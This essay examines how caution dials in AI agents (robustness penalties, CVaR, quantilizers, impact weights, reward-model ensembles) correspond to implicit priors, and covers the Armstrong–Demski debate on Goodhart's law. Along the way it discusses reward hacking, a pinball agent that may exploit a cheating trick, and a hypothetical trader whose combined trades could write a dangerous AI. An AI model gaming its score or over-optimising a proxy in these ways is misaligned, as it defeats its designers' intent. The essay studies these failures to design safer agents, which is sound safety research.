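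Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture. If they judge both urns by expected utility, with the same utility function, no single probability for red in the unknown urn explains this preference, because indifference between the colours implies a probability of one half, the same as in the known urn.

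In Hansen and Sargent's model, the adversary can distort beliefs about the unknown urn but not the stated odds of the known one. Suppose a ticket pays $100 or nothing, a person's utility is the square root of the dollars, and θ is 5. A ticket on the known urn gives even odds of 0 or 10 units of utility, so it is worth 5 units, or $25. A ticket on the unknown urn is worth only 2.83 units, or about $8. Strzalecki proposes using two such prices to infer first the person's utility curve for money, from the $25, and then θ, from the $8. Someone who was only risk-averse would value both tickets equally.

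The gap in price rules out a single risk attitude towards everything, but it doesn't prove that the person doubts the 50–50 belief about the unknown urn. Strzalecki's proof shows that the same choices also fit someone who is sure of 50–50 but has a second, stronger aversion to uncertainty that comes from that urn. By Strzalecki's uniqueness theorem, the choices determine θ and the reference belief once the scale of utility is fixed. Multiplying all utilities by 10 requires multiplying θ by 10, just as attainable utility preservation requires rescaling λ.

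Only the KL divergence and the exponential curve allow both descriptions. If the adversary's penalty uses another measure of distance between beliefs, no curved utility with a fixed belief reproduces the resulting choices. Nor can an adversary with a penalty on beliefs reproduce the choices from a utility curve that is neither exponential nor straight.

With an artificial agent, the designer decides which uncertainty the formula covers. Suppose a pinball agent knows from thousands of games that a difficult shot succeeds half the time, but doesn't know whether the designer counts the trapping trick as cheating. If θ applies only to the second kind of uncertainty, the agent will attempt the shot whenever doing so raises its expected score, and still be wary of the trick. If θ applies to both kinds, the agent will be wary of the shot as well as the trick, and its play will look like ordinary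 risk aversion.

Hashidate studies an agent with a separate penalty for each layer of doubt. The agent has several models of the world, considers possible errors in each, and also doubts the weights it gives them. Suppose a bet yields either 0 or 10. One model gives the better outcome a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and each model has a weight of one half, so the overall chance is 50%.

| Price of doubting each model | Price of doubting the weights | Value of the bet |
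|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.83 |
| Infinite | 5 | 3.55 |
| 5 | Infinite | 3.99 |

If θ = 5 in both layers, the bet is worth the same as a plain 50–50 bet at θ = 5, so the division into models makes no difference. Hashidate proves that the two layers reduce to one in this way only if their θ values are equal. A designer who uses a single θ throughout has therefore chosen, perhaps without meaning to, to treat doubt about a model the same as doubt about which model is right.

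### The worst share of outcomes

When losses are heavy-tailed, the exponential formula fails because it gives an option a value of minus infinity whatever θ is. The KL penalty's formula also failed for heavy-tailed rewards. Hahami and colleagues suggest using conditional value at risk (CVaR) in such cases. CVaR at level α is the expected reward in the worst fraction α of outcomes, so a smaller α means more caution. With ten equally likely rewards from 1 to 10, CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the worst two, 1.5.

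*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) also gives the dual form of this definition, in which CVaR is the lowest expected reward under any belief that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. CVaR can therefore be described in terms of beliefs, even though the original definition mentions only one distribution and looks like pure risk attitude. In the example, an adversary can raise the probabilities of rewards 1 and 2 from 10% to 50% each, and the expected reward is again 1.5. A quantilizer has the same kind of limit on how much it can multiply probabilities, but it moves the base distribution's probability onto the best fraction q of actions, while the adversary moves the agent's belief onto the worst share α of outcomes.

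CVaR is one of many convex risk measures. According to *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025), every such measure has a form in which an adversary chooses among alternative distributions and is penalized for departing from the original. Being able to write a cautious formula with an adversary is therefore generally weak evidence that its designer was worried about wrong beliefs.

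*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends the dual form to agents that act over many steps. The adversary can multiply the probabilities at each step by different factors, but the product of the factors along any path must be at most 1/α. If a robot makes three moves that each fail half the time, an adversary with a limit of 8 can make all three fail for certain, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With a limit of 2, it can make only one failure certain, or raise the chance of each to about 63%. So a designer who sets α to one half, which makes the limit 2, is allowing for a fairly modest amount of error in the robot's model, whether or not she intended to.

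However, the designer could not have written down the adversary's belief beforehand as a prior. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) point out in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* that the reweighting depends on which outcomes are worst, and this differs from option to option. For example, with two equally likely worlds and α set to one half, actions worth (1, 10) and (10, 1) each have a CVaR of 1, while an action worth (2, 2) has a CVaR of 2, so the agent chooses the third. The adversary must be certain of the first world to score the first action at 1, but certain of the second world to score the second action at 1.

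A coin toss between the risky actions distinguishes the two readings, much as the urns did. If CVaR covers all uncertainty, the toss pays 1 or 10 with equal probability. The worst half of the outcomes pays 1, so the agent still prefers the steady 2. If the adversary can distort only the odds of the two worlds, the toss has an expected value of 5.5 in both, so the agent prefers to toss.

### Caution that depends on the utility scale

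If the payoffs are utilities, no prior supports the steady action, because it pays 2 in each world and the coin toss averages 5.5. But suppose the payoffs are amounts x of something, such as money, and the designer's utility is −1/x. Going from 1 to 2 then adds 0.5 to her utility, while going from 2 to 10 adds only 0.4. In each world the coin toss has an expected utility of −0.55 and the steady action has −0.5, so the toss no longer dominates.

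If p is the probability of the first world, the risky actions have expected utilities of −0.1 − 0.9p and −1 + 0.9p. The steady action is at least as good as both when p is between 4/9 and 5/9. Other curves give other answers:

| Utility of an amount x | Sure amount as good as the coin toss | Beliefs in the first world that make the steady 2 optimal |
|---|---|---|
| x | 5.5 | None |
| √x | 4.33 | None |
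| log x | 3.16 | None |
| −1/x | 1.82 | 4/9 to 5/9 |
| −1/x² | 1.41 | 8/33 to 25/33 |

Moderate risk aversion isn't enough. Even with logarithmic utility, which makes doubling an amount equally valuable at any level, the designer should be willing to toss the coin. With enough risk aversion, however, some prior supports any steady amount above 1. No increasing utility supports a steady amount below 1 under any prior, because both risky actions are then better in both worlds.

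So calling the steady choice irrational presupposes a utility scale. Rosas and colleagues describe two methods that rank policies the same way. A designer can apply a curved utility function to the payoffs and take an ordinary average, or leave the payoffs alone and take a different kind of average, the certainty equivalent. A dial that looks like a strange way of averaging may therefore be an ordinary expected utility.

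The designer can't pick a utility curve just to justify one cautious choice, because the same curve applies to her other choices. Under −1/x, a gamble with a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 1 is worth the same as a sure 5.3, although it averages 9.1. If she would turn down a sure 6 for that gamble when the odds are known, −1/x isn't her utility, and she needs another defence of the steady action. Choices at known odds, like bets on Ellsberg's known urn, reveal her curve without involving her beliefs about the worlds.

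### Dividing the prior and multiplying the loss

Fixing the curve still leaves an ambiguity that is harder to remove, between the prior and the scale of the losses in each state. A Bayes rule minimises the sum, over states j, of πⱼ times the loss in state j. If we multiply the losses in each state by any positive weight wⱼ, divide πⱼ by wⱼ, and rescale the new prior to sum to 1, every product in the sum changes by the same factor, so the ranking of rules stays the same.

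Three designers of the pinball agent agree that caution loses 2 if the score is sound. The reviewer still objects to 80% of clips if the score is flawed and 20% if it is sound.

| Prior chance of a flaw | Loss from trapping if the score is flawed | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Chance of a flaw after silence | Play normally if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 80% | 20% | 44% |
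| 20% | 10 | 50% | 5.9% | 16.7% |
| 5.9% | 40 | 20% | 1.5% | 4.8% |

All three designers build agents that trap after silence and play normally after an objection. The designers disagree by a factor of more than eight about the chance of a flaw, but no sequence of observations would lead their agents to act differently in this problem, even with a more accurate reviewer or a hundred clips. Evidence multiplies each designer's odds by the same factor, and their thresholds differ by the same ratio as their starting odds.

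The statistician Herman Rubin built a theory around this ambiguity in 1987. According to Wechsler's *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (1991), Rubin wanted axioms weak enough to allow a consistent non-Bayesian approach, but found that they led to Bayesian behaviour anyway. His axioms concern which actions a person chooses from each set of options when randomising is always allowed. They yield a utility function for each state, but only up to scale, because multiplying a state's utilities by a positive number changes no choice within that state. Overall utility is a weighted sum across states, where each weight is the product of a probability and an arbitrary scale factor. The weights needn't form a probability distribution, and Rubin argued that a person can be coherent without separating them into belief and value.

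Rubin (2011), in *Prior Bayes*, dates the underlying result to 1947, the year Wald published his theorem on essentially complete classes. Rubin compares the scale problem to a group of people making a joint decision, the setting of Harsanyi's theorem. If we can't compare one person's gain with another's loss, we can't compare a gain in one state of the world with a loss in another either. Calling a separating hyperplane's weights probabilities therefore adds an assumption about how losses compare across states.

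In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the prior inferred from someone's choices can depend on which prize is assumed to have the same value in every state. Their example uses two currencies. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 150 in the other, and someone is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first and receiving a dollar in the second. They are then also indifferent between 100 yen in the first state and 150 in the second. If dollars have constant value, the inferred prior makes the two states equally likely. If yen have constant value, it gives the first state a probability of 60%. The person's choices are consistent with both priors.

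A designer could still try to reveal her belief by betting. If she would pay at most $2 for a ticket that pays $10 if the pinball score is flawed, then 20% is a reasonable estimate of the probability she assigns to a flaw, since a flaw would hardly change what a dollar is worth to her. The same bet works badly for the hazards that motivate many of these dials. For example, nobody would pay much for a ticket that pays out after the monetary system collapses, however likely they thought the collapse was.

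A change in an outcome's probability can also be offset by a change in its utility. Rosas and colleagues give a transformation that multiplies each outcome's probability by a positive factor 1 + cu, where u is the outcome's utility, then divides the utility by the same factor and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With c = 0.1, the even bet on 0 or 10 becomes a bet with a two-thirds chance of 5 and a one-third chance of 0, worth 3.33. A sure 5 becomes a sure 3.33, so the agent is still indifferent between them. The transformed agent is more optimistic about the bet but values winning less. This goes further than Rubin's weights because the new probabilities depend on how good the outcomes are.

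If choices can't fix a prior, it is unclear whether a hidden one exists. Wechsler contrasts Rubin's answer with that of Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability. Rubin held that a person who obeys the axioms has a true overall utility but may not know it, because working it out exactly could require an infinitely fast computer. De Finetti held that initial probabilities express a person's own belief, which "cannot be unknown to oneself". On his view, a designer who sets λ = 3 without thinking about probabilities has no hidden 25% belief, and an observer who calculates that figure is describing how her agent behaves.

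### One coefficient, two opposite attitudes

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train several reward models and combine their scores, which has reduced reward hacking in some experiments. They can take the mean of the scores, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that all three come from −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where the expectation is over the reward models and β corresponds to θ. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β goes to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

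The paper illustrates this with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly and two of which flag it. Suppose the eight give it 5 points and the two give it 0, for a mean of 4 and a variance of 4. The last column of the table is β log E[exp(r/β)], the inference reading of the same coefficient.

| β | Adversarial reading | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Inference reading |
|---|---|---|---|
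| Infinite | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.52 | 3.6 | 4.32 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 4.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4 | 4.94 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | Falls without limit | 5 |

Suppose a second response gets 3.8 from all ten models. At β = 1, the second response ranks higher under the adversarial reading, because the adversary raises the weight of the two dissenting models from 20% to 97%. The suspect response ranks higher under the inference reading. That reading's imagined judge, who always approves a response worth 5, approves the suspect response about 80% of the time and the second about 30% of the time, so uncertainty helps a response when it includes a good chance of a top score. The two readings rank the responses in opposite orders despite starting from the same 80–20 belief about the reward models and the same β, so a developer who reports only that β = 1 hasn't told us her belief or her risk attitude.

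The variance column shows a different failure. At β = 0.25 it gives the suspect response −4, although none of the ten reward models scores it below 0. However the adversary weights the models, their average score can't fall below the lowest one, so no belief about which model is right can justify −4. A variance penalty can therefore approximate a pessimistic belief when it is small, but stop matching any belief about the ensemble as the developer increases it.

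Developers usually tune the multiple of the variance instead of deriving it from β. Hahami and colleagues suspect that this tuning partly corrects for badly calibrated uncertainty. Reward models that make the same mistakes will agree too often, so their scores vary less than they should. A multiple of 2 applied to a variance of 4 subtracts 8 points, and so does a multiple of 0.5 applied to a variance of 16. A developer who chooses 2 may dislike uncertainty four times as much as one who chooses 0.5, or she may think her reward models understate the variance by a factor of four.

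## Is one dial setting the same prior across tasks, time and evidence?

A complete class theorem supplies a prior for one decision problem at a time. Wald's 1947 result starts from a given problem, with its own states, data and losses, and does not require different problems to have the same prior. But a designer often chooses a dial's value once and uses it across many tasks, over many steps and with varying amounts of data. The setting expresses one belief only if a single prior accounts for the agent's behavior in all these cases.

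A comment under *Complete Class* gives an example of a fixed procedure whose weights change. Nash bargaining divides gains between two people by maximising the product of their gains. If they have 10 points to share, each gets 5. For someone who weights the two people equally, this division is optimal, though tied with all the others. If each point the second person gives up is worth two points to the first, the first gets 10 and the second gets 5, which is optimal for someone who gives the second person's points twice the weight. The commenter said such weights were a rationalization of the result and were not the procedure that produced it, and thought the same criticism applied to Bayesianism. Demski largely agreed.

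The same thing can happen with beliefs. Suppose an asset will pay either 10 or nothing. A cautious investor considers every probability of payment from 30% to 60% and judges each trade by its worst case. She buys at prices below 3, sells short at prices above 6, and does nothing in between. Doing nothing at a price of 4 is optimal for someone who thinks payment is exactly 40% likely, and doing nothing at 5 is optimal for someone who thinks it is 50% likely, but no single prior explains both choices.

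Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, credit this kind of example to a 1992 paper by Dow and da Costa Werlang, which assumed that investors know the price when they trade. Investors can instead place limit orders, which trade only if the price reaches a stated level. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that an expected utility maximiser could place any limit orders that a cautious investor would. The investor chooses her whole plan before she knows the price, so her prior can link the payment to the price. For example, it could make the payment 40% likely if the price is 4 and 50% likely if the price is 5. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, had already concluded more generally that anyone who follows Wald's approach chooses as if she maximised expected utility, even if she uses minimax and her preferences violate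 the theory.

If we treat everything an agent will ever do as one decision, almost any undominated policy passes the test. The test is informative when the same unknown fact matters in several decisions and the prior for that fact would have to change with something irrelevant to it.

### From one task to another

In the earlier example, the 10% quantilizer had proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The formula linking q to the cost budget k makes this setting right for a designer who allows for an average hidden cost of 0.5. Suppose she then uses the agent on a task where the scores run from 0 to 1,000.

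| Range of scores | q | Budget for which this q is best | Guaranteed payoff if the budget is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 10% | 0.5 | 90 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 10% | 5 | 945 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.5 | 968 |

If she leaves q at 10%, the implied budget rises from 0.5 to 5. If she still believes the budget is 0.5, she should lower q to about 3.2%, because keeping it at 10% loses her 23 points of guaranteed payoff.

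Whether her belief has really changed depends on why the scores are more spread out. If the new game awards ten points for what used to earn one, hidden costs measured in points are also ten times larger, and a budget of 5 expresses the same belief in different units. A fixed q therefore suits a designer who thinks the proxy's errors grow in proportion to its range, but not one who thinks the errors stay the same size while the opportunities get better.

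Even a belief about proportions isn't quite enough, because the shape of the distribution also matters. Suppose the scores still run from 0 to 100 but follow u(s) = 100(1 − s)², so half the actions score below 25. A q of 10% now implies a budget of 0.93, and a designer who keeps the budget at 0.5 should use a q of about 7.2%.

When rewards are rescaled, a fixed KL strength τ keeps the same assumption about errors but changes the behaviour, whereas a fixed q does the reverse. The errors that a KL penalty guards against depend on τ and the reference policy, but not on the rewards. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and τ = 1, the agent took action C 56% of the time. With rewards of 0, 10 and 30 and the same τ, it takes C almost every time. A developer who has only changed her units must therefore multiply τ by ten to keep the same behaviour, but can leave q alone.

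A flat penalty can imply inconsistent priors even within a single game. Suppose a pinball agent faces a penalty of 3 points for using either of two tricks, both of which are cheating if the score is flawed. The first trick gains 2.5 points if the score is sound and loses 10 if it is flawed. The second gains 3.5 points if the score is sound and loses 40 if it is flawed. The agent declines the first and uses the second. Declining the first makes sense only if the chance of a flaw is at least 20%, but using the second makes sense only if it is at most 8%. An impact weight can avoid this problem because it multiplies a measure of impact. If the measure rates the second trick four times as high as the first, the penalties are 3 and 12, and a 23% chance of a flaw explains every choice between either trick and normal play.

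### How much data the designer plans to collect

The minimax rule for pinball with a reviewer was a Bayes rule for a 44% chance of a flaw. Without the reviewer, the minimax rule is to trap the ball with probability 1/6, which is a Bayes rule only if the chance of a flaw is 1/6 (about 17%). Hiring a reviewer can't make the score more likely to be flawed, so the "belief" behind minimax depends on something irrelevant to whether the score is flawed.

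A standard problem in statistics shows how far this can go. A designer wants to know what share θ of players would object to the trapping trick. She asks n of them, X object, and her loss is the squared error of her estimate. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, derives the minimax estimate by looking among the Beta distributions, a family of priors for a quantity between 0 and 1. Someone with a Beta(a, b) prior estimates the share as (X + a)/(n + a + b), as if she had already heard from a + b players, of whom a objected. Her expected loss is

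[nθ(1 − θ) + (a − θ(a + b))²] / (n + a + b)².

This is the same for every θ if a = b = √n/2, which gives the estimate

(X + √n/2) / (n + √n).

A Bayes rule whose expected loss is the same in every state must be minimax. A rule with a lower maximum expected loss would also have a lower average under the prior, which is impossible because the Bayes rule already has the lowest average.

| | 100 players | 10,000 players |
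|---|---|---|
| Prior behind the minimax estimate | Beta(5, 5) | Beta(50, 50) |
| Imaginary earlier replies | 10 | 100 |
| Range holding 95% of the prior | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| True shares for which it beats the raw share X/n | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

So a designer who plans a larger survey behaves as if she started out more confident that about half of players would object. Suppose 10 of the first 100 players object. If she planned to ask 100, her estimate is 15/110, or about 14%. If she planned to ask 10,000 and updates the prior for that survey as replies come in, her estimate from the same 100 replies is 60/200, or 30%.

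Hoff points out that the least favourable prior is not unique, because the estimate depends only on the prior's first n + 1 moments (the averages of θ, θ² and so on). Still, no prior fits both surveys, because the estimates for all possible values of X determine those moments, and therefore the variance. The variance must be about 0.023 to fit the survey of 100 and about 0.0025 to fit the survey of 10,000.

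The result depends on the loss function, though. Suppose the designer divides the squared error by θ(1 − θ), which makes errors count for more when nearly everyone agrees. The minimax estimate is then X/n, which is a Bayes rule for the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), whatever the size of the survey. So this designer passes the test, even though she also guards against the worst case.

### Many steps

A dial that limits each step separately may hardly limit a long sequence of steps. One 10% quantilization can make an action ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so five can make a particular sequence of five actions 100,000 times as likely. A designer who wanted to keep the limit for the whole sequence at a factor of ten, with the same q at each step, would need a q of about 63%. In the running example, that lowers the mean score per step from 95 to 68.

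Taylor compared two ways of quantilizing a pair of games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that much. A 12.5% quantilizer that treats each game separately names two numbers above 0.875, for an average total of 1.875. One that ranks pairs of numbers chooses among the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, for an average total of about 1.67. If all the hidden cost is in the pairs where both numbers are above 0.875, the first quantilizer's expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution, and the second's is 8 times.

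Quantilizing each step separately is safe enough if the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its steps. The expected total cost is then at most 1/q times the expected total under the base distribution, however many steps there are. In the five-step example, with a budget of 0.5 for each step, the agent averages a total score of 475 and its worst-case expected cost is 25. If costs didn't have to add up this way, an adversary with the same total budget of 2.5 could put it all on one sequence, for an expected cost of 250,000.

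Taylor's own counterexample is an automated trader that buys or sells one share every minute, with each choice equally likely under the base distribution. A separate computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. The trader could write a dangerous AI this way. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so a designer who assumed that harms add up across trades would conclude that the trader was at most twice as harmful. That assumption ignores harm from combinations of trades, though Taylor did not expect independent quantilizing to produce such a sequence. A designer who sets q at each step is also expressing a belief about whether harm comes from single actions or from combinations of them.

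Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The unknown penalty is attached to states and adds up over time. The agent's worst expected penalty depends on the largest ratio, across states, between the share of time the agent spends in a state and the share the reference policy would spend there, with later time counting for less. If the reference policy spends 2% of its time in a workshop and the agent spends 20%, the ratio for that state is ten, and it doesn't grow with the number of steps. Kosoy also showed that a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

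This leaves the designer to decide what counts as a state. If the states in the trading example include the contents of the recorded file, the enormous ratio returns. Kosoy also notes that, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy here depends on where the agent starts, because the worst possible penalty depends on the starting point. An agent that stopped halfway and solved the problem again from its current state could therefore abandon its original plan.

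### When new evidence reverses a plan

Agents that prepare for the worst member of a set of priors can have this problem even in small examples. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 10. If not, the agent bets on red or black and receives 10 if the bet is correct.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on black is worth 6.67, because it wins if the ball is black or yellow, and the chance of this is 2/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow. If there are no yellow balls, the chance of this is only 1/3, so the plan is worth 3.33 in the worst case. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

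When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it uses Bayes' theorem to update the chances of red and black under each possible proportion. The chance of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red from 1/3 to 1. In the worst case a bet on black is worth nothing and a bet on red is worth 3.33, so the agent switches to red and carries out the plan it had ranked lower. Indifference under a single prior can't fully explain this behavior. Someone who thought red and black equally likely might also switch, because the bets would tie, but the agent still switches if a win on black pays 11, and no single prior makes the bets tie in both cases.

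Updating a set of priors one member at a time is called the generalized Bayes rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that an agent using it can't learn anything without prior information, no matter how strong the data are. For example, if the pinball designer allows any probability of a flaw from 0 to 1, each objection from an independent reviewer multiplies the odds by four for every prior in the set, but the range is still 0 to 1. The paper also shows that under two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, the same evidence can widen the range under one and narrow it under the other. So a designer with a set of priors, unlike one with a single prior, also has to choose an updating rule.

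Diffractor found an update that prevents reversals for agents with a set of possible utility functions. After each observation, the agent keeps track of how well its policy scores on each utility function in the situations that did not arise. It can then focus less on the utility functions that its policy satisfies well there than on the others. Diffractor proved that an agent in a known environment can never get a better result, as judged from the start, by rewriting itself to pursue something else.

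The same idea works for the set of priors in the urn example. For each possible proportion, the agent still counts the 10 it would have received for a yellow ball, weighted by the chance of drawing one. Betting on black is then worth 6.67 under every proportion, and betting on red is worth 3.33 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. Suppose a yellow ball pays nothing. Betting on black is now worth nothing in the worst case, and betting on red is worth 3.33, so the agent bets on red. In both versions it knows that the ball is not yellow and faces the same two bets, but it chooses differently because of a payment it can no longer receive.

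One commenter on Diffractor's post thought consistency over time was the easier part of the problem. The commenter argued that if the limit on the proxy's error is correct, an ordinary quantilizer is already unlikely to build a harmful maximiser, and that the harder part is finding a base distribution for which the limit is both correct and tight enough to be useful.

### Choosing a successor

The Alignment Forum entry *reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. A satisficer isn't stable, because it may approve of building a maximiser.

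A post from April 2026, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, turns this idea into a theorem. In the post, an agent is consequentialist if its choice depends only on its list of options, each of which is a lottery with known probabilities. In the theorem's setup, a retiring leader must choose a successor, who will then face a scenario drawn at random. If one candidate would bring about the same results as the leader in every scenario, a stable leader's choice must lead to the same overall result as appointing that candidate.

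A simplified version of the proof shows why a leader who randomises will fail. Suppose that, when offered outcomes A and B, the leader tosses a coin. Now consider two successions:

- The successor will face either a choice between A and B or a scenario where everything leads to B, with equal probability. The first candidate would toss a coin, like the leader, for a 25% overall chance of A. The second would choose A, for a 50% chance.
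- The successor will face either a choice between A and B or a scenario where everything leads to an even chance of A or B, with equal probability. The first candidate would choose B, for a 25% overall chance of A. The second would toss a coin, like the leader, for a 50% chance.

In both cases, the leader's options are a 25% chance of A or a 50% chance of A. To be stable, the leader must end up with 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. A consequentialist can't do this, because it must respond the same way whenever its options are the same.

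Under the full theorem, the stable consequentialists are exactly the expected utility maximisers, with further utility functions to break any ties. A quantilizer that samples among actions with different outcomes is therefore not a stable consequentialist. This is compatible with Diffractor's result, in which an agent can randomise and still be stable in Diffractor's sense. That agent's choices also depend on situations that did not arise, so it isn't a consequentialist as the post defines the term.

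The theorem is limited as an argument about hidden priors because it assumes finitely many outcomes and known probabilities. It therefore yields a utility function but doesn't determine what an agent believes when the probabilities are unknown. It also requires stability in every possible succession, including ones no actual agent would face. The post doesn't present the setup as a realistic description of people, who seldom choose their own successors.

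### Dials that move by a rule

A defender of dials can reply that the number can change as evidence arrives. The impact weight λ equals the odds that something other than the stated reward matters. A designer might start at λ = 0.1. After seeing evidence four times as likely if another goal matters as if none does, she raises λ to 0.4. If she then sees evidence that favors the opposite conclusion by the same factor, she lowers it back to 0.1. Provided the penalty correctly measures the loss on the other goal, the agent behaves as a single prior would require at every stage. Keeping λ at 0.1 throughout would be inconsistent with that prior, because it would ignore the evidence.

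A rule for setting the dial represents a single prior only if it changes the dial as that prior would. The minimax estimate fails this test even though it follows an explicit rule, which adds √n/2 to the number of objections.

A quantilizer with a fixed budget comes close to keeping the same prior across tasks. If the designer keeps k at 0.5 and recalculates q for every task, she makes the same claim about the proxy each time. But the prior that makes the quantilizer optimal can still change when the available actions change. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the agent samples actions that score above 90, which is optimal if those actions are all really worth 90. Suppose the designer now blocks these actions and allows the same average overstatement of 0.5 on the rest. The agent then samples actions that score between about 80.5 and 90, which is optimal only if they are all equally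 good.

A prior that makes both policies optimal must therefore include hidden costs in both groups of actions. These costs average at least 0.95 under the original base distribution, almost twice the budget. If she drops the budget, a single prior is easy to find, because any policy is optimal for someone who believes every action is equally good. That belief would explain an agent's behaviour at any value of q, so it can't be what the designer meant by 10%.

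## Does writing the prior down work better than tuning a dial?

A designer can replace the dial with a prior by listing the utility functions that people might have and giving each a probability, then building an agent that maximises expected utility. When an agent instead maximises an approximate measure of what people want, the outcome tends to be much worse than the measure predicts. Researchers often call this over-optimisation Goodhart's law. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the work on low-impact agents, argued that it stops being a problem if the prior takes proper account of the designer's uncertainty.

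### Armstrong and Demski

In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot crosses a grid full of objects and loses points if it runs over a baby. It avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which people also cared about. If the robot instead treats the baby as one example of what people value, and assumes that about one in six unfamiliar objects also matters, it takes a longer route and crushes less. If people keep raising their estimate of how many objects matter, the robot can account for that trend by using a higher figure than their latest one.

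Armstrong accepts that such an agent can still seem to over-optimise. For example, a robot can stand on a left, middle or right square. It assigns a 50.1% probability to a reward function that gives 1 for each turn on the left, and 49.9% to one that gives 1 for each turn on the right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there, for an expected 0.501 per turn, although this earns nothing under the second reward function. Walking back and forth would earn something under both reward functions, but the robot would spend half its turns in the middle and expect only 0.25 per turn.

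Armstrong defends the robot. Before anyone knew which reward would turn out more probable, even a person who cared only about the right square would have approved of its policy. He thinks the policy seems wrong to us because we know that our own values have diminishing returns. If another turn on a square is worth 1/(1 + log n) after n turns there, or about 0.13 after 1,000 turns, the robot keeps returning to both squares forever. Armstrong's defence therefore requires the prior to include any diminishing returns, to put the utility functions on comparable scales, and not to leave out the right function or mark it down for being complicated. He considers the last condition the hardest to ensure.

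Abram Demski disagreed with Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He asked why maximising an average of several slightly wrong utility functions would be safe if maximising a single one is dangerous. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the right function has a probability of 40%. An outcome worth 0 under that function and 1 under all the others has an expected utility of 0.6, while an outcome worth 1 under the right function and 0 under the others has only 0.4. Without further assumptions, the right function is guaranteed some influence only if its probability is above one half.

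The right function may also be missing from the list. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses is true. If none is, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth indefinitely as evidence comes in. Demski thinks the assumption is unrealistic, because an agent is a small part of a world more complicated than any prior it can use.

Demski would also like agents to be calibrated, meaning that systematically raising or lowering their estimates would not make them more accurate. A Bayesian with a bad prior can keep overestimating even after many of its estimates turn out too high. Calibrated learning would correct this, but only for the kinds of action the agent has often met, and over-optimisation tends to lead to rare ones. His last objection was that an agent facing an adversary may need to randomise, as a quantilizer does, whereas a Bayesian never strictly needs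 to. He also liked that a quantilizer can safely optimise harder as its designer becomes more certain about the utility function.

Armstrong replied that he defines the right utility function as the output of a specified process, so a large enough list includes it by construction. He also said that the one-half threshold holds only if utility is roughly linear in resources. If the right function has a probability of 10% but falls by 100 when some key variable is lost, while the other functions gain 1, the expected change is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the agent protects the variable. The two agreed that adding such information to the prior helps, but they did not agree on whether it can remove the problem.

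In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong made a similar argument against worst-case rules, which judge each action by the utility function that rates it lowest. He argued that a designer with a good reason to use such a rule can put that reason into the prior. For example, if she thinks that losing any one of several things would be a disaster, the prior can record how bad each loss would be, and the agent can weigh those losses against possible gains. A worst-case agent can't weigh them this way, so once one necessary variable has gone wrong, it may sacrifice almost all of another for a tiny chance of repairing the first. Armstrong allowed that a cruder rule might be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down their preferences.

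He also found that, in his model, a prior that misjudges how many variables matter usually does little harm, but one that omits a variable or misjudges how it matters can be disastrous. Changing a dial's value doesn't fix an omission either, though a dial may limit the damage from things nobody thought to list.

A commenter raised the case of a driver crossing a minefield laid by an enemy. If the driver can't predict where the mines are but knows that the enemy wants to hit the vehicle, the driver should work out the enemy's best placement and choose a route at random in response. With one mine and two equally good roads, tossing a coin limits the chance of hitting the mine to one half, whereas an enemy who can anticipate a fixed choice will always mine the chosen road. This resembles a worst-case rule, but here the worst case is also a reasonable forecast because the enemy is trying to cause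 it.

### When the prior is wrong

A team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, studied the dispute with toy examples. Their *AISC team report* concludes that Bayesian reasoning can overcome Goodhart's law if the agent's beliefs are right, but that wrong beliefs can cause the problem again. In one example, the proxy is accurate for some actions and almost useless for others, and the agent can't tell which are which.

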